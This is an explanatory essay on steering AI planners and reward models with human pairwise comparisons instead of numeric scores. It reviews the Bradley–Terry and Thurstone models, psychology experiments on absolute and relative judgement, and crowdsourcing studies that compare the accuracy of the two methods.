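# Specifying a goal by human comparisons instead of scores

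## What does it mean to specify a goal by comparisons?

Specifying a goal by comparisons means telling a machine what to aim for by answering questions like "which of these two outcomes is better?", instead of writing a formula for success or scoring each outcome. The machine is a planner, a system that chooses actions or outputs to do well on an objective. An objective is a function that assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it is. Economists call that number utility. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and seeing what follows, call it reward and call the system an agent.

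A planner generates candidate plans, predicts or tries out where each one leads, and keeps the plan whose outcome has the highest score. Even a good search gives a wrong plan if the objective, which assigns the scores, is wrong. For many ordinary goals, nobody can supply an objective.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table. The robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles amounts to "the table is clean". Rewarding the robot for leaving fewer objects on the table might do for a first attempt, but it would also reward sweeping the plates onto the floor. Even where a formula is possible, it can be a poor one. The same researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand to make a simulated one-legged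 robot do a backflip. The robot did flip, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* it looked a lot less elegant than a robot that learned from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. That person made about 900 comparisons in under an hour.

### Three ways for the score to be missing

"There is no score" can mean three different things, and the case for comparisons is not the same in each.

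Sometimes a true score exists but the planner has no access to it. For example, a slide of infected blood contains a definite number of malaria parasites, even if nobody has counted them. Christiano and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They took Atari games and simulated robots that came with a reward function, hid the reward from the agent, and let it learn about the task only by asking people which of two clips was better. Because the researchers still had access to the hidden reward, they could use it to measure how well the agent did.

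In other settings a person could supply the score, but scoring everything the agent does would take too long. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question about a pair of clips. At four seconds a rating, someone would need about 2,000 hours to rate every two-second clip in a thousand hours of experience. Comparing every clip would also take too long, so the time needed is not by itself a reason to prefer comparisons. Researchers reduce it by questioning people about a small sample (less than 1% of the agent's interactions, in these experiments) and training a model to predict the rest. They can also do this with ratings, as an earlier system named TAMER did.

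Other goals have no score until someone judges. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model, and asks which is better. Food scientists faced the same problem long ago. In *Paired Comparisons*, the statistician Bradley (1982) recommended pairwise questions for experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available", and his main examples were taste and smell.

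Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) show in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* that a planner can still optimise in this last situation, where it has no function to maximise. They start from a preference relation alone and define the optimum as an option that is no worse than any other available option. They then measure progress by the distance between the set of options exactly as good as the current one and the set of best options. Neither definition uses a score. The approach requires preferences orderly enough for a best option to exist, and people's preferences may not be.

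The distinction also affects what counts as a mistake. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven judgement tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers could check answers against the truth for five of the tasks, such as estimating the distance between two cities. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, they had no correct answers, so they could only count how often workers disagreed with each other. Disagreement is a weaker test, because a crowd can agree and still be wrong about what anyone would want on reflection.

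### Oracles and the data they return

In computer science, an oracle is a source that answers one fixed kind of question, regardless of how it finds the answer. A scoring oracle takes one outcome and returns a number for how good it is, while a comparison oracle takes two outcomes and returns which is better. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) defines the comparison oracle precisely for a function f that the planner wants to minimize. Given points u and v, the oracle returns a single bit, which is 1 if f(u) ≥ f(v) and 0 otherwise.

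People make mistakes, so a realistic comparison oracle is sometimes wrong. If every answer has the same chance of being right, above one half, a planner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. This recovers the exact oracle but takes more questions. More often, the chance of a right answer depends on how far apart the two outcomes are. People can easily tell a spotless table from a filthy one, but they will disagree about two nearly clean tables. Scheinberg and Xiong leave this second kind of noise out of their framework because measuring how far apart two outcomes are already requires a score.

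The two oracles produce ordinal data, which give only an order, and cardinal data, which also give the sizes of the differences. In one of the tasks that Shah and colleagues ran, some people rated how relevant an image was to the search term "Internet" on a scale from 0 to 100, and others saw two images and picked the more relevant one. Ratings of 80, 60 and 10 would put three images in order and also show that the gap between the second and third is much larger than the gap between the first and second. Comparing the same images in pairs would give their order but not the sizes of the gaps.

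An ordinal question can still reveal cardinal information if one option is a lottery, which yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose someone finds B exactly as good as a fair coin toss between A and C. If that person values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, then B lies halfway between A and C on their utility scale.

In reinforcement learning, people usually compare stretches of an agent's behaviour. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that an agent passes through, and a segment is a short piece of one. Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors segments lasting one to two seconds. They used the answers to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts a score for any segment, including those nobody has seen, and stands in for the missing objective. In his textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, Lambert calls such models proxy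 objectives. The name fits because the agent optimises the model's predictions rather than people's judgments themselves.

### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

Getting from bits to scores takes an assumption about how answers depend on the scores one is trying to find. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

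If the hidden scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The link function is the curve that turns this difference into a probability, and here it is the logistic curve.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a food product. Tasters made 140 comparisons of versions 1 and 2 and chose version 2 in 112 of them, or 80%. The scores that best fit all the comparisons put version 2 ahead of version 1 by about 1.57. By the formula, that means 83%, or 116 choices out of 140. The fit is close but not perfect, as expected, because three free numbers have to account for the results of five pairings.

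The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model a quarter of a century before Bradley and Terry. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began with the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice. He explained it by supposing that each look at an item, a specimen of handwriting for instance, produces an impression of its excellence, and that the impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Someone who compares two specimens reports whichever impression happens to be higher at that moment. Thurstone took the fluctuations to be Gaussian, following the bell curve. In the simplest version, his Case V, every item's impressions have the same spread σ, and

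P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of one σ gives 76%.

The models differ in the shape of the noise. The Bradley–Terry formula results if the fluctuation in each impression follows an extreme-value distribution, which is somewhat lopsided, instead of a bell curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits. Bradley said the same in 1982, citing a trial of typewriter carbon papers among other evidence. Bradley–Terry is easier to compute with and to extend.

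Both models give each item one number and use the difference between two numbers to determine the odds. This shared assumption deserves more suspicion than the differences between the models. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observe that the standard statistical results about Bradley–Terry assume that true scores exist. That is harmless for parasites on a slide, but the fitting procedure will also return scores for poems, whether or not there is anything for those scores to measure. Thurstone acknowledged this openly, calling his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct".

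### Where the method comes from

Thurstone's law grew out of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli such as weight and brightness. His innovation was to apply the same arithmetic to things with no physical stimulus to measure, such as children's drawings, English compositions and opinions on public issues. The logistic version is nearly as old. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In one of their examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on different diets. Chess players still use Elo ratings, which are closely related to the logistic version.

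In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms of consistency, the person acts as if maximising the average of a single utility function. Decision analysts apply the theorem in interviews, where they offer a client choices between lotteries and work out the client's utilities from the answers. Lambert writes that later machine-learning practice relies on this theorem when it fits one number to human choices, though he thinks its axioms mostly fail for the people who do the labelling.

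Preference-based reinforcement learning developed from about 2011. Early systems asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips, which need roughly a tenth of the human time per answer, and combined the method with deep neural networks. Developers of language models then adopted it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

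### Why would asking for less ever be better?

An obvious objection is that comparisons contain less information than scores. Anyone who has two scores can see which is larger, but the scores can't be recovered from knowing only which is larger. A rating from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible values, while a comparison has two. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, no manipulation of data can add information about the quantity being estimated. So if comparisons are just scores with some information removed, the best estimate from comparisons can never beat the best estimate from the scores.

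The objection is correct for exact oracles. Two scores determine one comparison, so any method that succeeds with N comparisons would succeed with at most 2N scores. But in some settings the planner loses little by using comparisons, which is perhaps surprising. For smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with no abrupt changes of slope, Richtárik and Mahran found a method that needs about as many comparisons as the best methods need exact scores, up to logarithmic factors and over a wide range of target accuracies. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) had already proved in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* that, for noisy oracles and more sharply curved functions, the error shrinks at the same rate with comparisons as with scores.

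The objection could fail in three ways. It doesn't apply where no scoring oracle exists, because there are then no scores to lose information from. It also ignores how long each answer takes. If comparing is quicker than scoring, a person can make more comparisons than scores in an hour. Finally, it assumes that a person who compares two things first scores each privately and then reports which scored higher. If people don't do this, a comparison is a separate measurement with its own error, and the data-processing inequality does not apply to it. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption directly, and it did not hold on most of their tasks.

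## Why might people find it easier to compare than to score?

If people find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one, they must not be comparing by scoring each outcome in their heads, since that would take two scores instead of one. Psychologists have studied what people might do instead since the 1950s, at first with tones, lines and salt water, and later with lawsuits, gambles and second-hand goods.

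### No steady inner scale

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which people are given one item at a time and say which member of a known set it is. In one experiment, listeners identified tones by pitch. They never confused the tones when the set had two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more.

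Miller measured performance in bits. Identifying one of two equally likely items takes one bit, one of four takes two, and one of eight takes three. However many tones the experimenter used, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to sort the tones into about six classes without error. People could distinguish about five classes of loudness and four of saltiness. The average across the qualities Miller reviewed was 2.6 bits, or six to seven classes.

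A finer scale didn't help people convey more information when they judged the position of a marker on a line. They conveyed about as much when they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 as when they could use only the values that actually occurred. Hearing doesn't explain the limit either, because a listener who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten when the series are combined.

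People do much better when they only have to tell two items apart. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people could distinguish two neighbouring items almost perfectly when there were no others, but did considerably worse when the same two items were part of a larger set.

Stewart and colleagues explain this by supposing that people don't use a lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. In their model, a person judges the difference between the current item and the previous one, then adds it to the previous item's correct number, which the experimenter has announced. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, the answer is 6. People's errors fit the model fairly well. Their answers are biased towards the previous item, so a quiet tone gets too high a number if it follows a loud one. Stewart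 and colleagues knew of no experiment of this kind in which earlier items didn't strongly affect the answers. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, the same three psychologists found strong sequence effects when people only had to sort items into categories, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may not avoid the problem.

Other psychologists dispute the explanation. One group objected that people are more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model seemed unable to predict. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this effect when fitted to trial-by-trial data, though it underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments and argues against the model. Chandrasekaran (2019) describes a field still divided over whether people have direct access to magnitudes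 or store only the results of comparisons. But both sides have to account for the limit of about seven classes and the influence of the previous item, and these are enough to cause problems for anyone who rates thousands of outcomes one at a time.

Findings about tones apply less directly to essays or robot behaviour. The limit of about seven applies to items that differ in only one respect, and even then some people exceed it: those with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones. When experimenters varied six features of a sound at once and asked for a separate rating of each, listeners could distinguish about 150 classes. Essays also differ in many respects, but a rater has to put them all on a single scale of quality. The experiments Miller reviewed don't show how many levels of quality a rater can distinguish.

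### Agreement on the order, disagreement on the numbers

Even people who each score consistently may use different scales. Miscalibration means that one person's scale differs from another's, or from their own on another day. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) studied an extreme case, punitive damages, which an American jury can order a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each ten short accounts of a customer suing a firm over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, from 0 to 6, another rated how severely to punish it, also from 0 to 6, and a third named a sum in dollars.

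The same researchers describe the results in a less technical article, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They simulated juries by drawing twelve people's answers at random for each case and taking the median as the verdict. Then they drew new juries for the same cases and compared the two sets of verdicts. The correlation was 0.89 for punishment ratings but only 0.42 for dollar awards, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the case with the harshest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but the 95% range for a jury's award was $500,000 to $15 million.

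Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difficulty of scoring to what psychologists call scaling without a modulus. A modulus is a reference item with an agreed number, such as a noise that everyone is told to call 5. Without one, people make up their own. One listener might rate two noises 200 and 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. Both think the second noise is two and a half times as loud as the first. Their numbers can't be compared directly, but if asked which noise was louder, both would pick the second.

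The study is strong evidence against asking for numbers on an open-ended scale, but much weaker evidence against scores in general. Nobody in it compared cases in pairs, and the ratings from 0 to 6 did very well. The dollar scale, which had no upper limit and no reference points, was the one that failed. Simulated juries that rated punishment from 0 to 6 even predicted the whole sample's median dollar awards better than juries that named dollar amounts, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.69.

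Some miscalibration remained on the bounded scale. Men and women ranked the cases in almost the same order, but women's outrage ratings were about half a point higher on average. If a woman rated one plan and a man rated another, a planner could mistake the difference between the raters for a difference between the plans. Having either person compare both plans would avoid this problem, because raising both scores equally doesn't change their order.

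A person's rating scale can also change over time. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, warn that even after careful training, one person's ratings of image quality can vary substantially when they repeat an experiment on another day. They give the example of a well-known set of rated images, whose creators collected the ratings in seven sessions, each limited to a single type of distortion. The scales didn't match across sessions, and the creators needed eight more experiments, in which people rated some of the images again, to align them.

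### Christiano's argument against absolute ratings

Paul Christiano, who later led the Atari and backflip experiments, gives a more general argument in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines having to rate every action of an AI system between 0 and 1, and finds that it "feels really hard". His sense of how good an action is depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Say a robot clears half a table without breaking anything. This is good work if the robot usually drops the plates but poor work if it usually finishes the job, so someone who sees only the half-cleared table doesn't know which rating to give.

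Sunstein and colleagues found something like this in their experiment. Everyone judged one case on its own before seeing the other nine. People tended to place a case they saw alone near the middle of the scale. When they saw the cases together, they rated the serious ones as more serious and the mild ones as milder.

A rater could try to solve the problem by spreading ratings over the whole scale, so that any two actions that differ in an important way get clearly different numbers. Christiano objects that the ratings would then have to be both sensitive and consistent. If a slightly better action gets the same rating as before, the planner has no incentive to make the improvement. But the planner also compares ratings given at different times, so the rater's standards must not shift by more than a small improvement adds to the rating.

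Suppose a planner has two plans for cleaning a kitchen, identical except that in the second the robot also wipes the tap. The first plan is really worth 0.71 and the second 0.72. A rater who rounds to the nearest tenth gives both plans 0.7, so the planner never learns to wipe the tap. A rater who uses two decimal places could in principle reward the difference. But if this rater sees the plans on different days, and their ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05, the better plan will get the higher rating only about 56% of the time. To have a 95% chance of getting the order right, the rater would need to average about 135 days' ratings of each plan.

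If raters see both plans together, they may notice immediately that the plans differ only in the tap. Their mood and standards that day apply to both plans, so the effects cancel out. They may still miss very small differences, but they avoid errors caused by shifting standards.

Averaging works better than the example suggests, because a reward model learns from ratings of many similar outcomes and can smooth out some of the noise. But Christiano argues that even if ratings are sensitive and consistent on average, they introduce noise that direct comparisons would have avoided.

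Christiano considers two other ways to keep absolute ratings. In the first, an evaluator with unlimited time inspects the system, lists everything it could have done, and rates the chosen action against that list. He thinks this is fine in principle but impossible for any real evaluator. In the second, a critic proposes a different action, and the rater marks the original down if the critic's proposal is better. This is already a comparison, and he regards asking which action is better as a cleaner version of it. Comparisons can conflict with one another in ways that ratings can't, and he also proposes a way to handle this.

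Christiano expects comparisons to help most early in training, when everything the system produces would be rated near the bottom of the scale. A similar problem occurs at the top of the scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, note that when many items already have the highest possible rating, a recommender system can't tell them apart. They point out that it is easy to rate climate denial as harmful and an expert's account as reliable, but harder and more informative to decide which of two good explanations of climate change to recommend.

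In his essay, Christiano argues from introspection and offers no experiment. The example of the two plans also shows a gap in his argument. The rater's standard that day cancels out because the rater sees the plans together, and it would still cancel out if the rater then scored each one. Someone who sees both plans and scores them 0.71 and 0.72 avoids the drift and also records the size of the difference. So part of the benefit people credit to comparisons may come from seeing the options side by side.

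### Two things to hold in mind

To compare two items, a person has to understand both and remember the first while studying the second, a drawback that Christiano doesn't discuss. This is easy with two photographs, but with two long reports or videos it may be most of the effort. Fageot and colleagues accept that comparisons can be more mentally demanding than ratings, which often take a single click, but they suggest that the extra effort may lead people to think more carefully. They recommend collecting both, with quick ratings for broad coverage and comparisons to separate the best items. Experiments that time people on the two tasks can show which effect is larger for a given kind of item.

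### Seeing options together changes what counts

A more serious objection is that people may want different things when they compare than when they score. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, while those who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B.

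Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover. Someone who sees both can easily tell that one has twice as many entries as the other.

Hsee asked students to price two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. The distortion figures, 0.003% and 0.01%, meant little to most of them. When students saw both players, they offered more for the clearer one, but when they saw only one, the roomier player got the higher offers. Hsee then told other students that most players on the market had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. These students offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one player or both. This suggests that a rater with good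 reference points may not need a second option.

In the dictionary study, the comparison seems to have improved people's judgement, at least for anyone who wanted to look things up. Hsee (1998) found an even clearer case. When people saw only one of two dinnerware sets, they valued the one with 24 intact pieces more than the one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set contained the same 24 pieces, so nobody had a good reason to value it less, and people who saw both sets valued it more.

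It is harder to say which judgement of the CD players was better. A buyer takes home only one player and may never hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion, but will notice having to change discs. Hsee also describes an earlier experiment about a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements together, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. People who rated the settlements one at a time tended to rate the equal split higher. The extra $100 was easy to notice when both settlements were visible, but people who saw only one paid more attention to whether it was fair. Someone might endorse either judgement on reflection. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), Sunstein writes that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging is reliable.

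### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

People can also contradict themselves when they both choose between options and price them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with roughly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

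In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 127 of 173 students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. If choices and prices both came from a single inner value, people would ask more for the bet they had chosen. Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals, because Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that they were far more one-sided than random mistakes in choosing and pricing would produce. They also ran a version with 14 students who played for real money, answered every question three times and could revise their answers. Six students reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. One student, whose interview they published, chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. The pattern also appeared among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

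Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not by enough. A long shot needs a large adjustment, so its price ends up too high. In the main experiment, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payoff and the safe bets 7 cents below. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. Afterwards, one student said his view of a bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

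The prices are plainly distorted, but the choices were lopsided too, so they don't necessarily reveal what people really want. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, people's choices depended heavily on how much they could lose. The long shot's prize was between 1.3 and 100 times larger than the other bet's, but this ratio made almost no difference to which bet they chose. When people set prices, they based them on the prizes and ignored the losses. Choosing and pricing each drew attention to some features of the bets and away from others.

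Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money, and pointed out that their choices contradicted their prices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after the experimenter showed how someone could use their answers to take points from them over and over. The other two insisted that their choices and their prices both reflected how they felt.

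Comparing is a different kind of judgement from scoring, and people can find it easier even when it reflects their values no better. For example, a planner trained on side-by-side comparisons of CD players will learn to reduce distortion, even if no one can hear the difference at home.

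## Are comparisons more accurate than scores when the two are measured side by side?

Even if comparing items is easier than scoring them, it can produce less accurate answers. The direct way to test this is to give the same items to two groups, ask one for scores and the other for comparisons, and check both sets of answers against the truth.

### Seven tasks in two versions

Shah and colleagues recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for each of seven tasks and paid them 20 cents each. They randomly assigned each worker to either score items or compare them. Workers who scored gave a number for each item, such as the distance in miles between two American cities, the share of a box that a circle fills, or the number of words in a paragraph that contain mistakes. Workers who compared saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number.

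An estimate can be wrong by 10 miles or by 1,000, but a comparison is either right or wrong, so the researchers converted the scores into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups. If a worker estimated one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, the researchers treated this as a judgement that the first was longer. Two equal scores counted as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
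|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

For images and taglines, which had no correct answers, the "errors" are disagreements between workers.

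Workers who compared made fewer errors and finished sooner on all seven tasks, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. Workers who estimated distances in miles got the longer distance right little more than half the time, which is hardly better than guessing, while those who compared distances directly were right about five times out of six. On taglines and ages, the gap was only two to four percentage points. With about 50 workers in each version, gaps that small could easily be chance.

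If workers compared two distances by first estimating each in miles, their comparisons would be about as accurate as the ones the researchers computed from scores. The computed comparisons were worse, and far worse for distances, so the workers who compared items probably judged them differently from the workers who scored them, and the data-processing inequality doesn't apply. Someone can know that Los Angeles is farther from New York than Chicago is without having much idea of either distance in miles. Rounding may also explain part of the gap, because rounded estimates can produce ties, which count as half errors even if the worker could have said which item was larger.

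The times are for a whole task, and workers who see items two at a time may give one answer for every two items. So if the time halved, as it did for ages and piano notes, each answer wasn't necessarily quicker. For distances and spelling, though, the time fell by more than two-thirds.

Comparisons are also faster, so several workers can answer the same question to reduce errors further. Three workers comparing distances take 252 seconds in total, less than one worker takes to score them. If each answer has an 83% chance of being right and the workers err independently, the majority will be wrong about 8% of the time.

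### How much less noise comparisons need

A lower error rate per answer isn't enough to show that comparisons are better, because one comparison gives only one bit and a planner may need to know more than the order of the items. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how accurately anyone could reconstruct hidden scores from each kind of answer. Suppose there are d items and people give n answers in total. When people score an item, their answer is its hidden score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. When they compare two items, their answer follows Thurstone's model, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_o to the difference between the hidden scores. People score every item equally often, or compare every pair equally often.

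Their Theorem 1 concerns the minimax risk, which here means the average squared error per item that the best possible method can guarantee in the worst case. If n is large enough, this risk is

scoring: dσ_c²/n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n.

The formula for scoring gives the error of an ordinary average. With 10 items and 1,000 answers, each item gets 100 scores. If σ_c is 1, the average of those scores has an expected squared error of 1/100.

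In the formula for comparisons, κ equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an item with the highest possible score beats one with the lowest. If p is close to 1, κ is close to zero and the upper bound becomes very large. The bound grows because comparisons between items that are far apart nearly always come out the same way, so they show which item is better but little about the distance between them. It takes a huge sample to tell a 99.9% chance from a 99.99% chance.

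Both risks are proportional to d/n, so collecting more answers or adding more items doesn't change which method is better. Comparisons are more accurate if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, but the theorem locates the threshold only very roughly. Since κ is at most 1/4, the upper and lower bounds on the risk for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. For the bounds to guarantee that comparisons are more accurate, their noise would have to be less than about a ninth of the noise in scores.

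Real workers didn't need such a large advantage. The researchers returned to three tasks with known answers and repeatedly sampled five workers who had scored items and five who had compared them. They estimated the items' values from each group, this time leaving the scores as numbers. They then put the estimates and the true values on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the squared error. The average error on distances was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. On piano notes, it was 0.444 and 0.508, respectively.

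On spelling, where the two groups had made similar numbers of mistakes, scores narrowly beat comparisons, 0.350 to 0.358. The difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation between draws, which was 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for scores, so spelling is better described as a tie. Comparisons were better at getting the order right on all three tasks. Even on spelling, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.277 for comparisons and 0.129 for scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

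### The theoretical case for scores

Nihar Shah, one of the same researchers, later helped make the best theoretical case for scores. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) proved that scores can contain useful information beyond each rater's ranking of the items, even when raters' scales differ in unknown ways. Many people who work with ratings believe that only the rankings are useful in that case.

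Wang and Shah begin with two papers and two reviewers, each of whom reads one paper, assigned at random. A reviewer's scale may be distorted in any way, provided that the reviewer would always give a better paper a higher score. Because each reviewer ranks a single paper, someone who uses only ranks has to guess which paper is better, and will be right half the time. Picking the paper with the higher score may be no better. If one reviewer always gives scores above 0.6 and the other always gives scores below 0.4, the higher score shows only who read which paper. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case.

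A randomised rule does work. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability (1 + w(t))/2, where t is the gap between the two scores. The function w can be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as w(t) = t/(1 + t). The rule nearly always picks the higher score when the gap is large, and comes close to tossing a coin when it is small.

Suppose the papers' true values are 1 and 2. One reviewer reports the true value, and the other exaggerates and reports ten times the true value. If the exaggerating reviewer reads the better paper, the better paper scores 20 and the worse scores 1. The gap is 19, w is 0.95, and the rule picks the better paper with probability 0.975. If the exaggerating reviewer reads the worse paper, the better paper scores 2 and the worse scores 10. The gap is 8, w is about 0.89, and the rule picks the better paper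 with probability 0.056. The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 51.5% of the time.

The better paper leads by 19 points under one assignment and trails by 8 under the other, for a total of +11. This total is always positive because it equals the 1 extra point the accurate reviewer would give the better paper plus the 10 extra points the exaggerating reviewer would give it, and both reviewers must prefer the better paper. So when the higher score is misleading, the gap is smaller than it would have been under the other assignment, and the rule relies on it slightly less.

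Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores, to experiments in which many people rate each of two items, and to longer rankings. The result matters in practice because the usual correction for miscalibration can backfire. That correction assumes each reviewer is generous or harsh by some fixed amount and subtracts it. Wang and Shah quote the program chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried such corrections and generally found them harmful.

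But the gain in the example is only 1.5 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees only that it is more than zero. The rule is also measured against a weak alternative, ranks from people who never saw both papers. Under the example's assumptions, either reviewer would have compared the papers correctly every time after reading both. The theorem gives a good reason to keep numbers you already have, but it doesn't show that asking for a number is better than asking for a comparison.

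Wang and Shah also write that on quick online tasks, people's scores may not match the order they would give directly, and comparisons are often easier and faster. They limit their argument to work like peer review, where people spend enough time on each item for these differences to disappear.

### Slower judgements and more expert judges

Later experiments also mostly favour comparisons, although the advantage is often smaller than it was for city distances. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 workers give each of ten popular paintings one to five stars, give each any positive whole number they liked, and choose a favourite from every possible pair. The workers then saw three unlabelled rankings, one computed from each set of their answers, and rated how well each reflected their preferences. The ranking from pairs was rated highest by 243 workers, the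 ranking from stars by 107, and the ranking from free numbers by 98.

The comparisons had an unfair advantage, because ten paintings make 45 pairs but only ten ratings. Ten paintings rated on a five-star scale must also include ties, which have to be broken to rank them all. Comparing every pair is impractical for large sets, since 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs, but choosing pairs well can greatly reduce the number needed.

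*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) found that comparisons and scores ranked clips of animated figures in similar orders. The 130 participants watched the figures gesture as they spoke, chose which of two moved more like a human, and also rated the same clips from 1 to 5. Comparing was slightly faster, and participants agreed with each other more when they compared.

The gain was also modest in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's was between 0.78 and 0.92 when they made comparisons, and between 0.71 and 0.87 when they gave ratings. But the experts used the rating scale very differently from one another. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

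Comparing is not always quicker than rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no clear time saved when eight people judged captions for images. A rating took about ten seconds on average, much of it spent reading, and a person who compares two captions has roughly twice as much to read. Fageot and colleagues point out that for long videos or books, most of the effort goes into watching or reading the item. After that, it takes little effort to rate the item or compare it with others the person already knows.

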